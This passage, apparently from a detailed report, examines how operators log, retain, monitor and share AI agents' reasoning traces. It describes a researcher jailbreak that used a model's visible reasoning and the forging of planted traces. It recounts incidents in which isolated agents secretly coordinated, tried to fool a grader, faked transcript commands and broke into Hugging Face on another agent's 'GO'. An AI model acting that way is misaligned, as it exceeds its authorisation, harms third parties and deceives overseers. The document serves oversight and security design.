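| Claude Code's exported events | Tool use, timings and approvals, plus prompts, commands and results if the company switches them on | All reasoning | As long as the company chooses |
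| OpenAI's compliance logs | Prompts, answers, tool calls and user identifiers | Codex used with an API key; OpenAI's list of contents doesn't mention reasoning | 30 days |
| OpenAI's API abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts and responses, in some cases | Customer content, if the company has zero data retention | Up to 30 days by default |

Even Claude Code's fullest export option, which includes the complete requests and responses between the agent and Anthropic, removes the reasoning regardless of the customer's other settings. For Codex logs, OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, identifiers and token counts, and Elastic's description of the same logs adds tool calls.

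The way staff sign in can leave larger gaps. If a developer at the bank uses Claude Code with an API key, or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, no transcript appears. Codex has a similar gap (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs*). Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's API only an activity feed, which records events such as the creation of a new key but no prompts or answers. These companies have to save the conversations themselves, though they can save the summaries too.

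The feed does have one entry a bank might want, which records that an Anthropic employee accessed the bank's data and the permitted reason for doing so.

A company can also lack evidence because it started recording too late. According to Anthropic's training material, Anthropic captures transcripts from staff computers only while the customer has the compliance tool switched on. A bank that switches it on after an accident will have no captured transcripts of the accident from those computers.

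A transcript shows what the agent asked for and what came back, but not everything that happened on the computer. To establish which 4,000 customers disappeared, the bank would need its own database's log. It would also need to watch for gaps in the transcript, because Anthropic shortens long tool results unless the customer asks for more. Anthropic marks assistant messages that it can't match to a response it captured, which could matter if somebody disputes what the agent wrote.

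### When the provider keeps nothing

Many companies ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses. This protects confidential data but also removes evidence. When OpenAI's monitor stops an agent under this arrangement, the company may get no detailed explanation and can't resume the conversation. Companies with zero data retention therefore need to keep better records of their own than other customers do.

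Zero retention also makes some attacks harder to detect, because an attacker can spread the work over many sessions that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Covered Models* therefore requires at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer has set retention to zero. OpenAI took a different approach in August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The customer's content stays in storage the customer controls, where automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff see only an alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and investigates from its own systems.

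Anthropic has since announced a similar design. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let companies keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime it offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for internal use. For a bank, both companies' designs are clearly better than either handing over its data or having no monitoring across sessions. But neither company mentioned reasoning traces in its announcement, so a bank that stores the data shouldn't assume it will be able to read the traces.

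OpenAI's terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. A company should read this clause before promising its own clients that nobody else will store their data.

### How long should the company keep its own record?

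Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the company that uses it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. All three articles have been postponed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval.

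An agent that merges customer records probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides on loans is. The Act refers to events and never mentions reasoning traces, so a record of inputs, tool calls, results and human approvals will probably satisfy it. A company that relies on its vendor's copy may not have the records for long enough. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for only 30 days, so the bank would have to export them continuously to keep them for six months.

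Anthropic's six-year default creates the opposite problem, because the GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs. The bank can set a shorter period, but it should choose carefully, because older activity becomes unavailable as soon as the new period takes effect and lengthening the period later doesn't bring it back. Transcripts from Claude Tag, an agent that staff use in the messaging service Slack, have no default retention period and disappear if somebody deletes the channel. An employee could erase the record of an agent's mistake this way, accidentally or deliberately.

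A log detailed enough to explain an accident will also contain secrets. Anthropic warns that its transcripts don't mask passwords or personal data. If the bank's agent opens a settings file to fix a login fault, the password in that file goes into the transcript, where a thief could find it years later. Leaving tool details out of the log would avoid this, but then an investigator couldn't tell what the agent deleted.

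A better approach is to limit what leaked credentials can do and who can open the full log. The bank can give the agent credentials that expire within an hour and work only on the systems it needs. It can filter passwords out of the copy of the log that goes to its general monitoring software, keep the complete copy in a separate store, and record who opens it. Encrypted reasoning blocks should go in that store too, because they can contain passwords.

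### A configuration for the bank

Stopping an agent, investigating an accident and helping an employee finish a task require different information. The bank should set up a separate view for each.

| | Live monitoring | Investigation | Staff display |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | To the provider, raw traces and actions; to the bank, summaries, tool requests and results | Complete tool log, saved summaries, system prompt, model version and encrypted blocks | Progress updates, and the exact action that awaits approval |
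| Who sees it | Automated monitors, and a security engineer after an alert | Two named investigators, for one case at a time | The employee, and a second approver for risky actions |
| What they can do | Stop the conversation or revoke the agent's credentials | Suspend deletion of the records while the case is open | Correct, refuse or approve the action |
| How long the bank keeps it | Alerts for six months | Six months, or until the case closes | Until the task ends |

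Several of these features are off by default. The bank has to request summaries and save them, send the provider's alerts to its security team, and use an interface on which the provider can stop the agent. It should also make staff sign in with company accounts so that their sessions appear in the logs. Employees can correct the agent using progress updates, so they don't need the summaries on their screens. A fluent account of the agent's reasoning might also make them approve its actions too readily.

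The investigators still lack the raw trace. The bank should ask for a contract under which the provider decrypts the blocks from a serious incident and lets a named investigator read the result. Agreeing would carry little risk for the provider, because one incident produces too few traces for a rival to train a model on. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI advertises such a service. Until they do, a bank that chooses a closed model for risky work accepts that it may never find out why an agent went wrong.

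When deleting duplicate customers, the bank can manage without the trace if it has a good approval step. The request to delete 4,000 records exceeds the limit of 50, so the bank's software holds it and compares each pair. It finds the 300 with different dates of birth and shows them to the second approver, whether or not the model mentioned them.

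## What changes when an operator runs an open-weight model itself?

If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could read, keep or delete the model's raw trace without asking anyone, so it wouldn't depend on a provider to find out why its agent went wrong. But nobody outside the bank would be monitoring the agent.

Chinese open-weight models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to China's industry ministry. The People's Daily article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), which reports the figure, describes local deployment as crucial for users with very strict privacy needs. Not all of these users can run the largest models themselves. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Moonshot AI's flagship has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. At roughly 4.25 bits each, those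 parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, so an operator would need at least 19 such chips just to hold the model.

Many companies will therefore rent a host's machines. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists more than 15 hosts for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The host can read the traces unless the contract and technical arrangements prevent it, so a company that chose an open-weight model for privacy should check both.

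### What hiding the trace still protects

Hiding the trace doesn't stop anyone from copying an open-weight model, since anyone can download it and generate as many traces as they like. It also won't keep dangerous knowledge from a determined person, who can ask their own copy the same questions. Hiding it may still protect a teenager who uses a public chatbot and would never install a model.

Hiding the trace protects what the operator has added and strangers can't reproduce, such as the system prompt, customer records and conversations. If the bank's assistant works only from published rules and sees no customer data, its trace contains little to steal.

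The main exception is a model that the operator has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own data. If the bank had trained a model on ten years of dispute decisions, a rival couldn't download that version, but seeing its reasoning traces would help the rival copy it.

### How serving software separates the trace from the answer

An open-weight model outputs the trace and the answer as one stream of text, with markers showing where each part begins, as the software developer Ronacher explains. OpenAI's gpt-oss models label the trace "analysis", tool calls "commentary" and the answer "final".

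Most operators handle this stream through serving software such as vLLM, which loads the model and responds to requests. A component called a reasoning parser looks for the markers and puts the trace and the answer in separate fields. The operator has to select the right parser because model families use different markers. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, a guide to another serving system, lists different settings for Kimi, Gemma, Qwen and MiniMax models.

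If the operator forgets to enable the parser, vLLM returns everything in the answer field, and a chat window that displays this field shows users the whole trace. Some hosts also offer this combined output as an option. Cerebras, which runs open-weight models for other companies, has a "raw" format for gpt-oss that joins the trace to the answer with no separator, so a later filter would have trouble finding where the trace ends.

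Upgrading a model can also expose its reasoning trace. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, let operators switch reasoning off, but GLM-5.3 always reasons, and the old switch has no effect. An operator who relied on that switch could find reasoning in the visible answer after upgrading.

Other faults leave the user's screen looking normal but lose the trace. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, explains that OpenAI's original interface format had no place for reasoning, so each host had to choose its own. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* warns that the software has renamed its trace field and may stop supporting the old name. Logging code that looks only for the old name would then save an empty field. In *GPT-OSS with ChatOllama thinking process seems to be misconfigured* (esbh25), a developer describes debugging output that included the agent's tool calls but not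 its reasoning, which seemed to appear only after the settings were changed. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum reports both kinds of fault at once in a hosted gpt-oss model, which returned no reasoning field and left one of its internal markers in the visible text.

As with closed models, a low output limit can leave the answer empty. vLLM's set-up guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, suggests switching reasoning off or raising the limit. An operator that wants to monitor the trace should raise the limit.

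Operators should also remove the trace on the server rather than hide it on the page. If the page only collapses the trace, the user's browser still receives it, and anyone who knows how to inspect a web page can read it.

A simple test would catch most of these faults. The operator puts a harmless invented code in the system prompt, asks a question that the model can't answer without it, and checks that the code appears in the log but not in the browser's data. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model or software changes.

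### What do the developers advise?

OpenAI gives the clearest advice. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it explains that it put no direct training pressure on either model's traces, hoping that operators would build their own monitoring on them. Because of that decision, it also warns against showing users unfiltered traces.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链* ("How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss"), a separate guide from the same day, is stricter. It tells operators not to show raw traces to end users at all, and adds that a trace might reveal rules from the operator's instructions. Yet in the same guide, OpenAI asks hosts to follow a convention under which the server returns the raw trace unless the request excludes it. This suits developers who want to study the reasoning, but if an operator lets users' browsers call such a server directly, users can choose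 whether to receive the raw trace.

Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among the large open-weight models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The guidance for this generation mostly covers how to get the models working. In the Kimi K3 model card, Moonshot AI requires operators to send back the complete reasoning with each new message, but doesn't advise them on who should see it or say whether the company trained the traces to look a certain way. DeepSeek supplies scripts with V4 Flash that split the model's output into parts.

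An operator could reasonably apply OpenAI's display advice to these models too, but it can't assume that their traces are equally good for monitoring, because the developers may have trained the traces to sound polite.

Operators also need to handle the models' reasoning differently between messages. OpenAI advises operators to remove the reasoning from finished turns before they send the conversation back to gpt-oss, while Kimi K3 needs the reasoning from every turn. A patient's diagnosis in an early trace would be gone from a gpt-oss conversation after the answer, but would stay in a Kimi K3 conversation to the end. With gpt-oss, an operator that wants an audit record has to save each trace before removing it.

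### The key in DeepSeek-R1's trace

In 2025, the security company Trend Micro showed that a visible trace can reveal a secret the model was told to keep. Its researchers put an API key, which works like a password between programs, in DeepSeek-R1's system prompt and told the model not to disclose it. A user then asked a question that didn't mention the key but required the model to write a sample request to the service. The model drafted the request with the real key in its trace, but left the key out of its final answer.

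In another test, the model refused to impersonate someone. The researchers asked it about its rules on impersonation, found exceptions in the reasoning trace, and used them to word a request that got past the refusal.

Trend Micro also ran a large set of automated attacks, which succeeded more often at stealing sensitive data and producing insecure output than at other goals, such as generating toxic text. In its summary, the company blames the visible trace, but in the body of the article it only suspects a connection and calls for more research. The cautious version is right, because the researchers compared different kinds of attack on one model. Measuring the trace's effect would require running the same attacks with the trace visible and then hidden, which any operator of an open-weight model could do before launching a product.

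Trend Micro recommends removing the reasoning trace from chatbot responses. It also recommends never putting secrets in a system prompt, which matters more because the answer can leak them too. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b failed to protect its exact system prompt about 17 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability.

Running a model locally doesn't remove every outside risk either. HiddenLayer, another security company, warned that running DeepSeek-R1 on local machines could mean enabling a setting that allows code supplied with the model to run. If that code were malicious, it might be able to read every trace on the machine.

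### What the operator gains

The operator's monitor can read the raw trace rather than a summary. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against a policy the operator writes. A hospital could run it beside its main model, so that neither the traces nor the alerts leave the building. The hospital would need to test it on traces first, because filters often judge traces less accurately than answers.

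The operator could also measure how much a monitor misses when it reads only summaries, which customers of closed models can't do.

Investigations benefit most, because the operator can keep the exact version of the model for as long as it likes. Suppose the lender that counted one car loan twice had used such a model. An investigator could proceed like this:

1. Load the same model with the same system prompt, settings and application data.
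2. Run the decision many times, since even identical settings may not reproduce the original text word for word.
3. Put the original trace back, stop it just before the sum, and correct the double count.
4. Let the model continue from there, again many times, and count how often it now approves the loan.

If correcting that line usually turned a refusal into an approval, the investigator would have good evidence that the line mattered. This evidence is much stronger than reading the trace and assuming it is faithful. The test could still miss a cause that never appeared in the trace, such as the applicant's name. The investigator would have to test for that by changing the application.

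### What the operator loses

The same freedom to edit makes a trace easier to forge. Moonshot AI's example for Kimi K3 supplies the model with a trace in which it picks five numbers and reveals three. When the user asks for the other two, the model should give the two from the trace. The developer wrote that trace by hand, so the example shows how someone else could plant reasoning for the model to continue from. If a public chatbot accepts the conversation history from the user's browser, a user could insert a trace in which the model has already concluded that a refund is due. The operator can prevent this by keeping the history on its own server.

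A forged record is also a problem after an accident. A plain-text log lacks an encrypted block's built-in check against tampering, so an employee could delete an embarrassing sentence from it. The operator should send each trace, as soon as the model writes it, to a separate store that the people who run the agent can't edit. Even then, an outsider has to trust that the operator stored the original.

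The operator also loses the provider's other safeguards. No provider will stop a dangerous conversation, ban an abusive account or notice that the same attack has hit other companies. A small company may have nobody to build replacements.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken monitoring. For example, a bank might train its assistant on examples with short, tidy traces because they cost less to generate, and end up with a model whose traces no longer mention uncertainty. Researchers saw a similar side effect when they trained a version of gpt-oss-20b to control its reasoning.

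Not all fine-tuning has this effect. To see how dangerous gpt-oss could become, OpenAI trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, using a method that it says preserves the model's reasoning behaviour. That is good for monitoring, but an operator can't conclude from normal-looking traces that a model still refuses unsafe requests. An operator should rerun its monitor's planted test tasks after any fine-tuning, and on any modified version it downloads from a stranger.

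### A hospital's internal server and its public chatbot

Suppose a hospital runs gpt-oss-120b for two purposes. Doctors and nurses use it on an internal server to search patients' records, and the public uses a chatbot on the hospital's website to ask where to go for treatment. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, the model scored close to OpenAI's o3. But it scored only 30 out of 100 on the hardest conversations, and OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Both services therefore need someone to catch mistakes.

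A doctor asks the internal assistant about a patient's allergies, and it answers that the patient is allergic to penicillin. In its trace, the assistant notes that the patient later took amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, without a reaction. The doctor would want to know this, has the training to judge it, and is already allowed to read the record. Showing the trace would do little harm, provided the assistant can open only that patient's record and so can't copy anyone else's into its reasoning.

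Even so, a busy doctor shouldn't have to search a page of reasoning for the amoxicillin. The hospital should instruct the model to list conflicting entries in its answer, with links to the record. It should also add a button that opens the raw trace for difficult cases.

The public chatbot's traces would have different readers. Its system prompt might list the symptoms that lead to an urgent appointment, and a user who saw the list in a trace could claim to have those symptoms to get one. A frightened user with chest pain might also read that the model first considered anxiety, and stop reading. Neither problem has much to do with the model itself, which any user could download.

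| | Internal server | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Staff who have logged in | Anyone |
| What the trace may contain | The patient's record | The user's symptoms and the hospital's appointment rules |
| What the user sees | The answer, conflicting entries and the raw trace on request | The answer and a short, filtered summary |
| Who can open stored traces | Investigators, under the same rules as for patient records | A few named staff |
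| How long the hospital keeps them | Long enough to investigate a complaint about treatment | A few weeks, unless someone reports a problem |

Storage would not be an obstacle. If staff made 2,000 requests a day and each trace was 3,000 tokens long, the traces would total about 24 megabytes a day, or less than 9 gigabytes a year. Checking the monitor's alerts would cost far more than storing the traces. The public chatbot would probably produce more alerts because strangers can attack it at any hour.

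A hospital that doesn't have the staff to run an open-weight model for both patients' records and a public chatbot should use it for the records, where local control helps most. The chatbot could run on a closed model, whose provider already watches for attacks, as long as the contract protects what users type about their health.

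## What should AI agents working together show one another?

Suppose the hospital's public chatbot could ask the internal server whether a clinic had a free appointment. Two agents running on different companies' models would then exchange messages about a patient, and the hospital would have to decide whether either should also see the other's reasoning.

When a lead agent delegates parts of a task to other agents, the operator has to decide who sees each agent's reasoning. Agents send one another messages, such as requests and results, which they write for the recipient. An agent may also share its reasoning trace, which it wrote only to do its own work, with other agents or with a monitor that takes no part in the task. The operator can allow some of these exchanges and not others, for instance by letting agents send one another only messages while a monitor reads every trace.

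### Results alone, or the reasoning as well?

Privacy is the clearest reason to pass on only results. If an agent searched a customer's account, its trace could reveal purchases unrelated to the question. Passing on everything also costs more because the next agent has more text to process. In the sample response from OpenAI's guide, the full text is about seven times as long as the answer alone. A lead agent with ten helpers would process the extra text from all ten, and would process it again at each later step if it stays in the conversation.

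Traces can also spread mistakes. An agent may consider a wrong idea and drop it, or quote a hostile instruction from a web page and ignore it. Another agent that receives the trace may adopt the idea or follow the instruction. A short result can still be wrong or hostile, but it gives an attacker less room for instructions and a filter less text to check.

The case for passing on reasoning is that a result is hard to check without it. If a helper reports only that it found no earlier disputes, the lead agent can't tell whether the helper searched the right account. Agents that know what others have tried can also avoid repeating it.

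Most of these benefits don't require the raw trace. A helper can return its result with the sources it used, the searches it ran and any remaining uncertainties, which might take a hundred words. There is more reason to share the full trace when the lead agent has to find a flaw in a long argument, such as a mathematical proof, and the trace contains no secrets.

When agents belong to different companies, closed models may prevent them from sharing their reasoning directly. On several recent models, Anthropic's servers drop reasoning that arrives from an account with no link to the one that created it. The helper would have to restate its reasoning in a message to the lead agent. Because that message would be written for a reader, it could leave out as much as any other answer.

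### A standard for opaque agents

The Agent2Agent protocol is a shared standard for handing work from one agent to another. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*). The project's introduction, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, says it is for "opaque agentic applications", which can work together "without exposing their internal state, memory, or tools". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that this helps protect private data and intellectual property. A reasoning trace could reveal all of these, so an opaque agent would presumably keep its trace to itself.

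As IBM describes the protocol, agents don't have to reveal their inner workings, but they may still explain themselves. Two companies could agree, for example, that their agents will send sources and doubts with every result. The protocol also supports continuous status updates, and Bhagwat counts eight states a task can be in. A lead agent can use these to see how far the work has got, but not whether it is sound.

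When companies don't fully trust each other, hiding their agents' reasoning from one another is a sensible default. But each company can then monitor only its own agents' reasoning, even when the harm comes from how the agents interact.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

A lead agent often receives a helper's reply as tool output, just as it receives a search result. Gema, Rajani and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) that models are less likely to acknowledge an influence that arrives this way. They gave 15 open-weight models questions, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the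 trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, by margins ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. OLMo's figure overstates the problem, because the model seldom followed evidence from tools. Gema and colleagues therefore also measured unacknowledged influence as a share of all answers. If half of a model's answers follow the user's views, and 60 per cent of the traces behind those answers record the decision, the share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20 per cent. Every model also did worse with tools on this measure, by 3 to 21 points.

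Instructions didn't reliably narrow the gap between how open models were about the influence of tools and about the influence of users' messages. Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the influence of users' messages. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

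Reading the traces helped the monitors little. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna to score how far a model had tailored each answer to the user's views. Without the trace, it scored an answer that followed those views above one that didn't 71 to 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the trace raised this by 1 to 2 points when the evidence came from the user and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, improved by 2 to 3 points in both cases.

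The experiment didn't use a real pipeline; the researchers wrote the tool calls, and the influence was a user's opinion rather than another agent's conclusion. Adjusting an answer to suit someone's politics also takes little reasoning, so the models may not have needed to write it down. Gema and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which agents found hints in files during longer tasks, and 72 per cent of the cheating came with an explicit rationale in the trace. Even so, an operator shouldn't rely on a lead agent's trace to reveal which helper swayed it. The monitor should also get the helpers' messages, labelled with their senders.

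### How 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started collaborating and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe what happened.

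The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a code called a flag. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared a server, Artifactory, for installing software packages.

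During training in May, agents had already begun leaving one another notes on this server. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it. The server failed a week later. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

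Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder on the rebuilt server and used the folder's name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages in the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaw, and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts for how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, which led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the grader worked.

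On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on them. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the worker programs behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day it connected that activity with the attack.

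#### What a single trace showed

Some traces were revealing on their own. Before the board's founder asked for help, the founder's trace included "Could communicate via cache names!" Another agent's trace included "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Traces also helped make sense of the messages. The founder's first post was a string of abbreviations that included "NO_CONSUMER". The trace showed that the founder had by then concluded its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit.

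A reader can't tell from a single agent's trace whether a message it received deserves trust. In OpenAI's account, one agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, reasoning "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Someone who read only this trace might conclude that a person in charge had approved the attack. They would have to check who sent the message to learn that the approval came from another agent with no authority to give it.

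The record of an agent's actions can also be false. Some agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found faked commands or results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases it found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the grader and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which helped the investigators.

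#### Why investigators joined the traces

To work out how the agents cooperated, METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and METR could not tell from them how sophisticated the coordination was. OpenAI then supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. With these, METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and a likely author for six more.

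The larger set showed how much a few agents directed the others. One agent, which had taken over notes from the founder, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. It also had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks. A volunteer's trace might show that another agent had pressed it to take part, but not that the experiment was one of many in an organised project.

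The joined records also give some evidence on how sharing information helps and harms agents. The founder saved its successor work by noting that some source code didn't need to be inspected again. But the founder also passed on the mistaken belief about the grader, and hundreds of agents built on it. When an agent wrongly predicted that their machines would restart at a certain time, others soon corrected it because they could see that the restart hadn't come, but they had no such easy way to check what the grader did. The agents spread the mistake about the grader through messages, so hiding their traces from one another would not have stopped it.

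Poor records made the investigation harder. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them, and machine restarts had erased some records. Any agent could post under any name, and one impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, though one apparently trusted a signature without checking it. An operator that designs a pipeline can avoid these problems by having its own software record the sender and time of every message.

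There was also too much text for people to read, so METR used about $400,000 of API credits to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model may have made mistakes that nobody caught.

#### Would a monitor have stopped the attack?

OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It says the system it had deployed by late August "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

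The claim is plausible, because the founder's reasoning openly described the board before it existed. A monitor could have caught this from one trace, without combining it with other records. However, OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so a monitor from early July might have done worse. The claim also depends on traces being informative, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor.

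An alert also achieves nothing if people let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI could also have used a check that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, like the one in its coding agent, where a second model can review risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested.

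### An invented example: three agents and one hotel charge

Suppose the bank now uses a lead agent, which runs on a closed model, to handle the disputed £84 charge. It has a records agent, which runs on an open-weight model on the bank's own machines. It also exchanges messages with an agent that belongs to the hotel company and runs on another vendor's model. The case goes like this:

1. The lead agent asks the records agent whether a booking explains the charge.
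2. The records agent searches the account. Its trace covers a year of purchases, but its reply is short: the date fits a booking in March, but the hotel names differ slightly.
3. The lead agent sends the hotel's agent the amount, date and payment reference, and asks for proof that the customer stayed there.
4. The hotel's agent replies that the guest stayed, that the charge is valid and that the bank should close the dispute. It attaches no booking record.
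5. The lead agent refuses the refund. Its trace mentions the matching date but neither the different names nor the hotel's request.

A monitor that read only the lead agent's trace would find an ordinary refusal. If it also read the messages, it could see that the records agent had raised a doubt, that the hotel had supplied no proof, and that the lead agent had then decided in the hotel's favour. The bank could test whether the hotel's reply swayed the lead agent by rerunning the last step several times without it. If the lead agent then usually granted the refund or asked for a booking record, the reply probably did sway it.

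| Recipient | What it should receive | What it should not or cannot receive |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | The complaint and both helpers' replies, labelled with their senders | Either helper's trace |
| Records agent | The question, and permission to read this customer's account | The hotel's messages |
| Hotel's agent | The amount, date and payment reference | The customer's other purchases and the bank's refund rule |
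| The bank, as operator | Every message, tool call and result, the records agent's raw trace and a summary of the lead agent's reasoning | The raw traces of the lead agent and the hotel's agent |
| The bank's monitor | The same records, joined by case number while the agents work | The same two raw traces |
| The monitor at the lead agent's provider | The lead agent's raw trace and the messages it received | The records agent's trace |

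The records agent doesn't need to pass on its trace, because its reply contains the one doubt that matters. If it had reported only a match, the lead agent would have had no reason to ask for proof. The bank should therefore require every helper to report its doubts and sources. It should also regularly compare the records agent's replies with its traces to check that the agent does this.

Labelling the hotel's reply as a claim from an outside party may help, but the lead agent could still follow the reply without acknowledging that it did. A firmer safeguard is a rule in the bank's software that prevents a dispute from being closed based on a merchant's claim without a booking record.

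The bank still wouldn't know whether the hotel's agent had found a real booking or invented one. The bank could ask the hotel company to keep its agent's trace under the same case number for six months, so an investigator could later match the two companies' records. If the hotel company refuses, the bank can still demand the booking record, which is better evidence of a stay than the agent's reasoning.

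## Who can check reasoning that the public cannot see?

The bank can ask the hotel company for a booking record instead of the hotel agent's trace, but it has no such substitute for its own AI provider's raw traces. Suppose the provider says its monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful tasks. The bank could plant some harmful tasks and count the alerts, but if few arrived, it couldn't tell whether the monitor was weak or the traces contained nothing for it to detect. The bank would also learn nothing about how the model behaves inside the provider's company, where staff may use it long before release. Checking these things requires access to the traces, which a few outside organisations began to get in 2026.

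### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw traces. It wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

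METR sent each company a private report, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently at any point before releasing its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it depends on good relations with the companies, that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these limits makes them easier to believe, but companies can evidently influence what the public learns even without the right to approve the report.

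### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company began to give a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Their access presumably covers raw traces, which METR had already read in the pilot. METR publishes its own results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

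Redactions can still remove most of what a reader would want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

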